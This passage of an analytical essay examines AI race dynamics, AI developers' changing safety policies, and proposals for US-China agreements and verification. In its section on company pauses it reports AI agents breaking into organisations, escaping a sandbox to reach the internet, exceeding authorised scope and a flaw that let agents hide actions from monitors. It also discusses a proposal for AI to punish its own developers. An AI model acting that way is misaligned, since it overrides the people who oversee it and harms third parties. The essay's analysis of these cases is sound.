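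In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, uses research on preventive attack to describe a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They can tell leaders how much powerful AI could change the world, or mostly keep quiet and hope that the technology brings stability when it arrives. If leaders come to believe in powerful AI, war becomes more likely. Clark notes that most people would immediately choose to inform them, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. The models of the AI race suggest that the right choice also depends on whether leaders learn more about the prize or about the danger.

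So far, few leaders seem to think a decisive moment is close. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of official opinion in China suggest that experts there see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that this could change if either side came to expect a strategic defeat. Low odds of war today are therefore weak evidence of what the odds would be if one side believed its rival was a year from AGI.

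### Preventive reasoning in simulated crises

Researchers can use language models to simulate leaders' decisions, since they cannot run experiments on governments facing a rising AI power. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

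The games used seven crises. Every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Before choosing, each model had to assess the situation and predict its opponent's move. It then announced an intention, which did not have to match its move. Occasionally the simulation replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and only the side that made the move knew it was unintended.

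Two of the crises simulated a power transition between a rising challenger and a declining leading power. Payne reports that preventive reasoning appeared in all of these games. In one, Claude wrote that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further" and had to seize the opportunity.

The finding is less impressive than it sounds because much of the reasoning came from the instructions. The declining side was told that appearing weak would accelerate its decline. At most six of the 21 games used these crises. No rule that Payne sets out made the challenger stronger over time, so the models were responding only to a description of a power shift. The reasoning also did not always lead to bold action. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in its three power-transition games and lost them all.

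A deadline made more difference to GPT-5.2. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This resembles the way a known end date can undermine cooperation. But the crises with deadlines also had more alarming storylines, such as an imminent nuclear attack or the overthrow of the government, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

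The models are poor stand-ins for governments in other ways too. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, while no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. States do make concessions, as the Soviet Union did over German unification. The two sides also couldn't negotiate a division of what they were fighting over, so the game can't test why bargaining fails. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

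The games are better evidence about the models themselves. They suggest that a language model will readily argue for preventive action when its instructions say that the time to act is running out. Armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and support decisions. An official who asked such a model about a fast-rising rival might get that argument even if the rival's rise was too small to justify acting on it.

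## Have AI developers dropped safety commitments because rivals were gaining?

The closest real cases of early exit involve AI companies, which have promised limits on their own work in policies they can rewrite. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready, citing other developers' behaviour as a main reason. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some of their work anyway, after security incidents.

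### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't keep up with its safety procedures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards at each one. Anthropic promised that if a model became too capable for the existing security during training, the company would pause training until it had put better security in place.

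In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a comparison of the first two versions, lists this footnote among the additions in the second.

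Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and made competitors central to the policy. It separates what the company will do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now, "highly capable" means that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The table shows what each version requires when safeguards are not ready.

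| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic clearly has a significant lead | Pause | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A competitor goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic lowers its requirements | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell what competitors are doing | Pause | Anthropic uses its judgement |

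The last row may matter most in practice. Under the old policy, the pause stayed in force even when Anthropic was uncertain about competitors. Now Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that every close competitor is being careful. If there are five such competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 90% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have strong evidence about all five only 59% of the time.

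The promise to delay while in the lead also limits how long a delay can last. If Anthropic were six months ahead and considered three months a significant lead, it could stop completely for only three months before the promise lapsed, assuming its competitors kept their pace. It would then be free to resume while still three months ahead. Competitors could shorten the delay further by speeding up.

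Anthropic can still pause in other situations, as it clarified in April 2026. A July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. Other developers can't count on this, because the decision is left to Anthropic. The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. If the industry is creating a high level of risk and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it has to publish an analysis of how it compares with them. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the risk report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy.

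### Were rivals the reason?

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic says "this situation has not yet arisen". It acted on a forecast, before any competitor had overtaken it during a pause, which fits the theory of preventive action.

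The fit is looser in other ways, because Anthropic names no particular competitor and describes no sudden gain in anyone's abilities. Anthropic's argument is closer to Tan's, which assumes that somebody else will deploy anyway. Anthropic's argument is weaker if competitors would also wait.

Under the timing model, Anthropic also had little reason to change the policy so early. It hadn't stopped building, so it had nothing to rebuild, and it could publish a new policy on the day it took effect, so it didn't need to give notice. It could have kept the pledge until just before it would have had to pause. Anthropic may have acted early to protect its reputation, since revising a promise in advance looks better than breaking it once it becomes hard to keep.

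The old policy was also becoming harder to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of changes to the policy that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have forced a pause, but the next one required security against state-backed hackers.

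In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons why the old one had become difficult to keep:

- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
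- American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and Anthropic could not count on the federal government to require the same safeguards of everyone.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

These problems would have existed even if no competitor were gaining, but they would have been easier to tolerate, because a long pause sets a company back much more when others keep working. Ordinary commercial pressure is another possible explanation. Anthropic has since announced a $65 billion funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and has filed draft papers for a stock market listing. A company with investors to satisfy has reason to avoid a long pause whether or not it fears that a competitor will gain lasting power. Competition contributes to both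 motives, so the published reasons don't distinguish between them.

People who had understood the original pledge as unconditional criticized the change. They argued that if the pledge had always depended on other developers, Anthropic could have written it that way. The earlier policy did take competitors into account in the footnote, but it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only in a particular emergency, whereas version 3.0 requires no emergency. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the new version the most significant update to the policy so far.

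OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, which Anthropic counts as a success. If companies copy each other in strengthening their commitments, they may also do so in weakening them.

### What a competitor clause allows

OpenAI has a comparable exception in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. When it updated the framework in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set itself four conditions:

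- It would rigorously confirm that the risks had changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

On a later page, OpenAI calls the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company planned to change its safety rules.

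OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released a high-risk system, whereas Anthropic's old footnote could have allowed it to act when a competitor was about to pass a threshold. Acting on a forecast avoids falling behind, but if two developers both have a clause like Anthropic's, one might relax its safeguards because it expects the other to go ahead, and so give the other the same reason to relax. Under OpenAI's clause, this chain reaction can't start until somebody has released a high-risk system.

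Even then, the third condition may offer less protection than it seems. Suppose one careless release creates a 5% yearly chance of severe harm, and four other developers then relax their safeguards, each adding one percentage point. Each can argue that its own addition is small, but the four additions together raise the risk to 9%.

### Why companies paused anyway

If competition had made restraint impossible, Anthropic and OpenAI would not have paused any of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. Several security incidents led them to do so:

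- In July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had since paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
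- In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
- At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

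These cases show that a company can pause while its competitors keep working, but not that it would pause for long. If AI time horizons double every four months, a competitor's horizon grows by only about 6% in 11 days. Competitors gain too little in a few weeks to test whether a company would still hold back if it faced a large shift in power.

The companies also had their own reasons to stop, because an AI system that breaks into other organisations can expose its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Lawsuits and lost customers, like the liability Tan proposes, hurt only the developer responsible. This may explain why companies stop after their own systems cause trouble but won't promise to stop because of a danger the whole industry shares.

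OpenAI also used the September pause to fix problems it would have needed to fix anyway. It had AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Competitors would have found it hard to rely on the result. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. A competitor deciding whether to match a pause would know even less than these reviewers, who had inside access.

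### Calls to slow down together

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for three steps: outside evaluators working within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

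The theory would predict this pattern. Letting in evaluators probably slows a company only a little, so it can do this without waiting for others. A deliberate slowdown would set it back much more, and neither company promised to slow down alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that a joint slowdown wasn't needed and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

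On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These measures, like letting in evaluators, could help companies check each other's claims, but they would not by themselves stop any company from gaining on its rivals.

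### What governments have been willing to limit

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but their agreements so far do not slow development. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

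Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks about cooperation.

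American policy also aims to preserve the lead. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. Three days later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump later suggested exports of advanced chips had helped other countries catch up. A government that regards any narrowing of its lead as a loss is unlikely to accept a pause that lets its rival close the gap.

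The Shenzhen meeting produced one limit on what states hand over to AI. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also argues in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that this agreement is unrelated to competition over AI.

That may be true as long as removing people from such decisions offers little advantage. If AI could plan and launch operations much faster than commanders could approve them, each side would have a reason to drop human approval before the other did. Neither could easily check what happened inside the other's command system. Bessent described an agreement between two countries, so other military powers would remain free to delegate these decisions to AI, and their progress could put pressure on both countries.

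## What could make it safe to stay in an agreement?

A member has less reason to leave early if the holdout gains on it more slowly, if staying is worth more, or if the holdout can make believable promises about how it will use its later strength. The member also has to expect that its partner won't cheat. Most proposals address only one of these conditions.

### Slowing the holdout

Export controls on chips can slow a state that hasn't joined the agreement. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that states working together to stop a technology from spreading often don't need the consent of the states they exclude. The United States could impose chip controls alone because chip companies elsewhere depended on American design software.

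Export controls tend to weaken over time. Excluded states develop substitutes, companies that lose sales press for exemptions, and governments ignore violations by their friends. Pressure to loosen the controls grows as the danger seems to fade. After the Cold War, for example, a looser system replaced the strict Western one. An agreement that made people less afraid of AI could therefore weaken the controls that protect the agreement.

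Controls that only partly work could also make a holdout more dangerous, because a state short of computing power may use less of it for safety. If a holdout has 100 units of computing power and needs 80 to keep up its pace, it has 20 left for safety testing. If controls cut its supply by 15%, it could keep up its pace by cutting testing by 75%, to 5 units.

A register of advanced chips, or location trackers on them, would make controls easier to enforce. Following goods across borders is less intrusive than watching what a state does at home. But if advanced AI runs on the same chips as the rest of the economy, few countries will accept limits on buying them.

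### Staying ready to resume

A member that can restart quickly can safely wait longer before leaving. In the timing model, a party on the slower path gained 1.01 from the agreement if it could resume at once, but only 0.01 if rebuilding took one period. If keeping a trained team and idle chips let it resume at once but reduced its payoff by 0.1 per period, it would gain 0.71. Staying ready would be worthwhile even if it used up half of the agreement's value in each period.

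This fits the view of Emery-Xu and colleagues that major powers prefer agreements whose sudden collapse would not leave them at a decisive disadvantage.

A secret project also needs expert staff and chips, so a member that keeps them on hand could be suspected of running one. Members could reduce the suspicion by storing idle chips at sites that both sides watch, so that neither could switch them on unnoticed. Each would still get less warning of the other's exit.

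Another way to stay ready is to limit the use of new systems while letting research continue. A state can respond to a rival's deployment faster than it can start a research programme. This approach works for dangers that come from using AI, but many of the worst may come from developing it.

### Sharing technology with the side that is behind

*The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager (2022), is the best-developed model of how to make staying more valuable. It has two states, one of which leads by some number of discoveries. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser a lasting loss. Ordinary discoveries are useful too, especially to a state that has them to itself.

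The leader and the laggard can avoid a race if the laggard stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them then stays the same, and the leader keeps the final breakthrough. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

Under this deal the leader is sure to win, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research.

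Whether both sides accept the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each period, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, so a leader working alone needs 25 periods on average. Both sides accept the deal if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and if it is three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

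It applies when ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If they are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop racing even without a deal. If they are worth too much, no gap between the leader and the laggard is large enough to make it safe to stay in a deal.

Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. In the example, the side that loses the race takes a loss of 4 per period. If that loss were only 1, the laggard would accept the deal however large the gap, but the leader would have too little to fear from a race and refuse to share.

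#### Why not just pay the laggard?

If the leader paid the laggard to stop its research, the leader would keep pulling ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat, and could then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this and would resume its research before then. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may fail from the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research.

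Sharing technology avoids the problem by preserving the laggard's threat to resume, but for some parameter values in the model, cash payments work and sharing doesn't.

Sharing does not always require good monitoring. Even if the laggard could do research in secret, it might prefer not to, particularly when the breakthrough is far off, because research costs money and risks accidents. If the leader could hide its discoveries, the two could agree that it will hand some over every few periods. But a leader with a run of bad luck might have nothing to hand over, and the deal would collapse even though nobody had cheated.

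Stafford and Trager compare the model with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Many states without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and the final text promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. But one historian denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, and some studies find that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek weapons.

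#### What sharing could do about a holdout

If the holdout is behind, members could offer it technology in return for restraint. However, the leader in the model keeps making discoveries, while members that had halted their own research would have only their existing lead to give away. If they were two discoveries ahead in the example, a single transfer would reduce the gap to one, and the holdout would then rather race.

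If the holdout is ahead, it would be the one sharing technology to keep the members from racing, but only as long as they could plausibly resume. This gives members another reason to stay ready to race.

In either case, the deal makes waiting more rewarding for the laggard but doesn't protect it once the breakthrough arrives. The laggard accepts that it will lose. A promise to share the final prize, as in Tan's proposal, would bring back the commitment problem.

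Protection can also make staying in an agreement more valuable. Small states accepted limits on nuclear weapons partly because great powers offered to defend them. Nobody can offer the United States or China comparable protection. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons fits this finding, because nuclear weapons were a substitute and a better deterrent. The ban also had no verification system, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

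### Making the stronger side's promises believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They aim to prevent war, but a holdout could use similar measures to persuade members of an agreement to stay.

Such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Leaders may also be replaced or change their minds, so good intentions now may not last until the state gains its advantage.

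A state can try to show restraint by accepting a cost. What matters is whether the cost depends on its later behaviour.

| Type of signal | When the state pays | Example | Can it deter an aggressive leader? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow rules | No |
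| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued funding for that work | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

#### The signalling game

Patell and Guest's formal model explains the last column. In the model, State A is going to gain a decisive advantage, and State B doesn't know whether A is restrained or aggressive. A chooses a signal, and B then decides whether to start a preventive war.

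In an example with invented numbers, each side loses 10 in a war. B loses 100 if A tramples it. A would gain 50 from trampling B if A is aggressive, and nothing if A is restrained.

If A would face a penalty of at least 50 for breaking its promise, even an aggressive A would keep it, so B can stay at peace without knowing which type of A it faces.

A can't prove to B that it is restrained by paying a sunk cost. A restrained A would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 60, because peace also gives it the chance to gain 50. An aggressive A would therefore pay any amount that a restrained A would, so B learns nothing from the payment.

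The model also allows for a restrained leader who may later turn aggressive. B stays at peace only if

p ≤ c/V

Here p is the chance of that change, c is B's cost of war, and V is B's loss from being trampled. The limit is 10% in the example. This rule matters when the penalty is below 50, because a larger penalty would also deter a leader who had turned aggressive.

#### Doubt makes reassurance easier

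Rivals are hardest to reassure when they are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to abuse it. Patell and Guest think real governments would be much less certain.

Suppose B sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that A will get it if it is, and a 50% chance that A would then abuse it. The overall danger is 12.5%. A can bring this down to B's limit of 10% by reducing the chance of abuse to only 40%. If B were certain that A would gain the advantage, A would have to reduce the chance of abuse from 50% to 10%.

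Reassurance also needs to last only until the situation changes, for instance because the rival expects to catch up.

Promises strong enough to prevent a war might not keep a member in an AI agreement, because leaving does a state less harm than fighting. If leaving meant a loss of 2 instead of 10 and halved the danger, the member would leave once the chance of being trampled rose above 4%.

#### Measures a government could take now

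Patell and Guest propose combining several modest measures. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI systems should behave. Congress could tighten its oversight of covert action. The law currently lets a president delay telling the congressional intelligence committees about an operation and sets no fixed deadline for doing so.

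Depending on their wording, new laws might not cover a first strike that relied on AI. One earlier war powers bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI strike might be over sooner and involve no soldiers. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were nearly ready.

#### Removing the option

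A more ambitious approach is a foreclosure guarantee, which makes trampling impossible or very difficult. A state could build AI that lacks the abilities needed for trampling or refuses to help with it, but developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Even then, ordinary scientific research could produce weapons, and a safe AI system might help to build an unsafe successor.

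States could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. These would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and neither side could cause them to detect a false attack or miss a real one. A missile that shuts down over a rival's territory would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its own location.

### Who could punish a party that already dominates?

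Sytsma and Moon found that when AGI is close, only consequences that come after it arrives may still deter cheating. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who defects should lose more than they gain by defecting.

To deter defection, a punishment has to take away more than the defector gained, because the defector might escape it. If a defector gains 100 and the punishment only takes back that 100, defecting is worthwhile as long as there is any chance of escaping punishment. If the punishment takes away the gain and another 50, defecting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of punishment is above two-thirds.

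Manheim proposes that the future AI system itself enforce the agreement. If it shares broadly human values, it will understand treachery and could refuse to reward developers who break the agreement, or punish them. If people publicise the agreement widely beforehand, developers may find it almost impossible to keep out of the system's training data. They would then have to worry that the system would turn against them for breaking the agreement.

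Manheim acknowledges that the system might be misaligned or loyal only to its makers. He argues that proceeding would be foolish in either case because nobody could trust the system. But a government might trust an obedient system more than one that could punish it. The proposal also requires AI that will act against the people in charge of it, while much safety work is meant to keep AI under human control. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least slightly.

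It is unclear whether the idea would work against a holdout. Manheim wants AI systems to enforce any widely endorsed norm, which could include one the holdout rejected. But his argument relies on an AI system recognising treachery, and a holdout hasn't betrayed anyone because it never signed the agreement.

#### Deposits and automatic penalties

The other option is to put something valuable beyond the rising party's reach before that party becomes strong. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

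Deposits have three problems:

- If the depositor gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then to break its promise.
- A deposit may lose its importance as the depositor grows. Assets worth 5% of an economy are worth only 0.5% after the economy has grown tenfold.
- A dominant state might take its assets back by force. Destroying them as soon as it attacked anyone would make this harder, because it would have to strike its victim and the holder of the deposit at the same time.

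Penalties could also take effect automatically, for example by cutting power to military data centres after a first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because UN sanctions would return after a participant reported a serious violation unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty is harder for a powerful state to block, but a false alarm or a rival's trick could trigger it.

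All of these arrangements are weakest against a party that can overpower everyone else. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would keep AI from giving anyone that much power, other states could still punish a defector in ordinary ways, and deposits would add to the penalty. Either way, the strong party has to accept the arrangement while others still have leverage over it.

### Catching a partner that cheats

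Sytsma and Moon argue that a government can't vouch for companies it doesn't oversee, so verification begins with domestic oversight. War on the Rocks describes how a limited verification system between the United States and China might work. National laws would require AI companies and cloud providers to keep records that are hard to alter. A joint body would compare the records with inventories of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong.

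No verification system would remove all doubt, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Better technology might not settle such arguments about AI, because analysis that detects more cheating can also reveal more secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off.

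Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, the United States and China could also gather their own information about compliance. The agreement is meant to assure each country that neither the other nor anyone else is advancing, so both would have to watch outsiders as well as each other.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that countries negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree on warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself or making cleverer attempts to manipulate tests. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, the countries would slow or pause particular kinds of work.

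This would let members give up less until the danger was close. But a holdout would not have to slow down when the members did, so it would gain most at that point, which is also when AI would be advancing fastest.

### Would the United States and China cheat under Plan A?

The most detailed dispute about cheating concerns Plan A, the course of action that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that the two countries would regulate advanced AI together, so that each could take time over safety without fearing that the other would race ahead.

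*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises how the plan would make cheating difficult. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with open ones.

The plan would also make progress reversible, so that if the deal broke down, the countries would lose the computing capacity they had added since signing. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or they could build the data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

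#### Fear lowers the limit as well as the temptation

Two governments frightened enough to sign such a deal might not want a secret project, which is one reason to expect compliance. The counterargument is that frightened governments would also agree on a lower limit, and each would still gain by going slightly above it.

A small example shows that both points are partly right. In it, AI advances in steps, and each step is worth 10 to a country, but the country loses 4 if its rival takes the step too. The first step exposes both countries to a danger of 1, the second to a danger of 2, and so on.

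If the countries advance together, the fifth step is worth 10 − 4 − 5 = 1 to each and the sixth is worth nothing, so they agree to stop after five. A country that secretly took the sixth step alone would gain 10 − 6 = 4. If it continued alone through the ninth step, its total gain from cheating would be 10.

If every step were twice as dangerous, the countries would agree to stop after two. Taking the third step in secret would again be worth 4. But the gains would run out after the fourth step, and the total would be only 6.

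Greater fear therefore doesn't change the temptation to go slightly over the limit, but it reduces the total gain from cheating. If a secret project cost 8, including the risk of discovery, it would be worthwhile when fear is lower but not when it is higher. Monitoring also discourages cheating by raising the cost of a secret project.

States also sometimes keep promises that no longer suit them. The record of alliances suggests that this is too unreliable to depend on alone.

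#### Can a small secret project catch up?

A secret project with 1% of the world's computing power would be far behind at first, but better methods could make up for its lack of chips. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given result every year, the project could match the declared data centres' initial capabilities after about six and a half years, before Plan A's ten-year delay ended.

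The plan favours transparency about research, but this would help the secret project, because its staff could read about each new method. Some kinds of progress are harder to copy, such as large collections of training environments or software that a company has designed together with its chips. Regulators could steer companies towards these.

Friedman's broader objection, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He adds that even with verification, each side would still have to trust the initial declarations of computing power, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors, and that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet.

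The kill switches partly address Friedman's main point, because a country that left would lose capacity it had gained under the deal. They work well when the two members are the only serious competitors. If a country outside the deal is also building AI, destroying the members' new data centres would leave both members further behind that country. Plan A would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, so it depends on few of them staying out.

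### Which measures reach a holdout?

Many of these measures affect a holdout only if it chooses to take part.

| Measure | Effect on a holdout that refuses to cooperate |
| --- | --- |
| Chip controls | Slow it, if it depends on foreign suppliers |
| Members' readiness to resume | Doesn't slow it, but shortens its head start |
| Technology sharing | None unless it accepts the offer |
| Pledges, deposits and limits on weapons | None unless it adopts them |
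| Manheim's agreement | Uncertain, because its own AI would have to enforce the norm |
| Inspections and kill switches | None, because they bind only members |

Chip controls and sharing could support each other. Members could withhold chips from a holdout and offer to lift the controls if it joined. But it might accept the chips, build up its strength and then leave. If the members instead gave it remote access to chips in a third country, they could cut off that access when it left, though it would keep whatever it had already learned.
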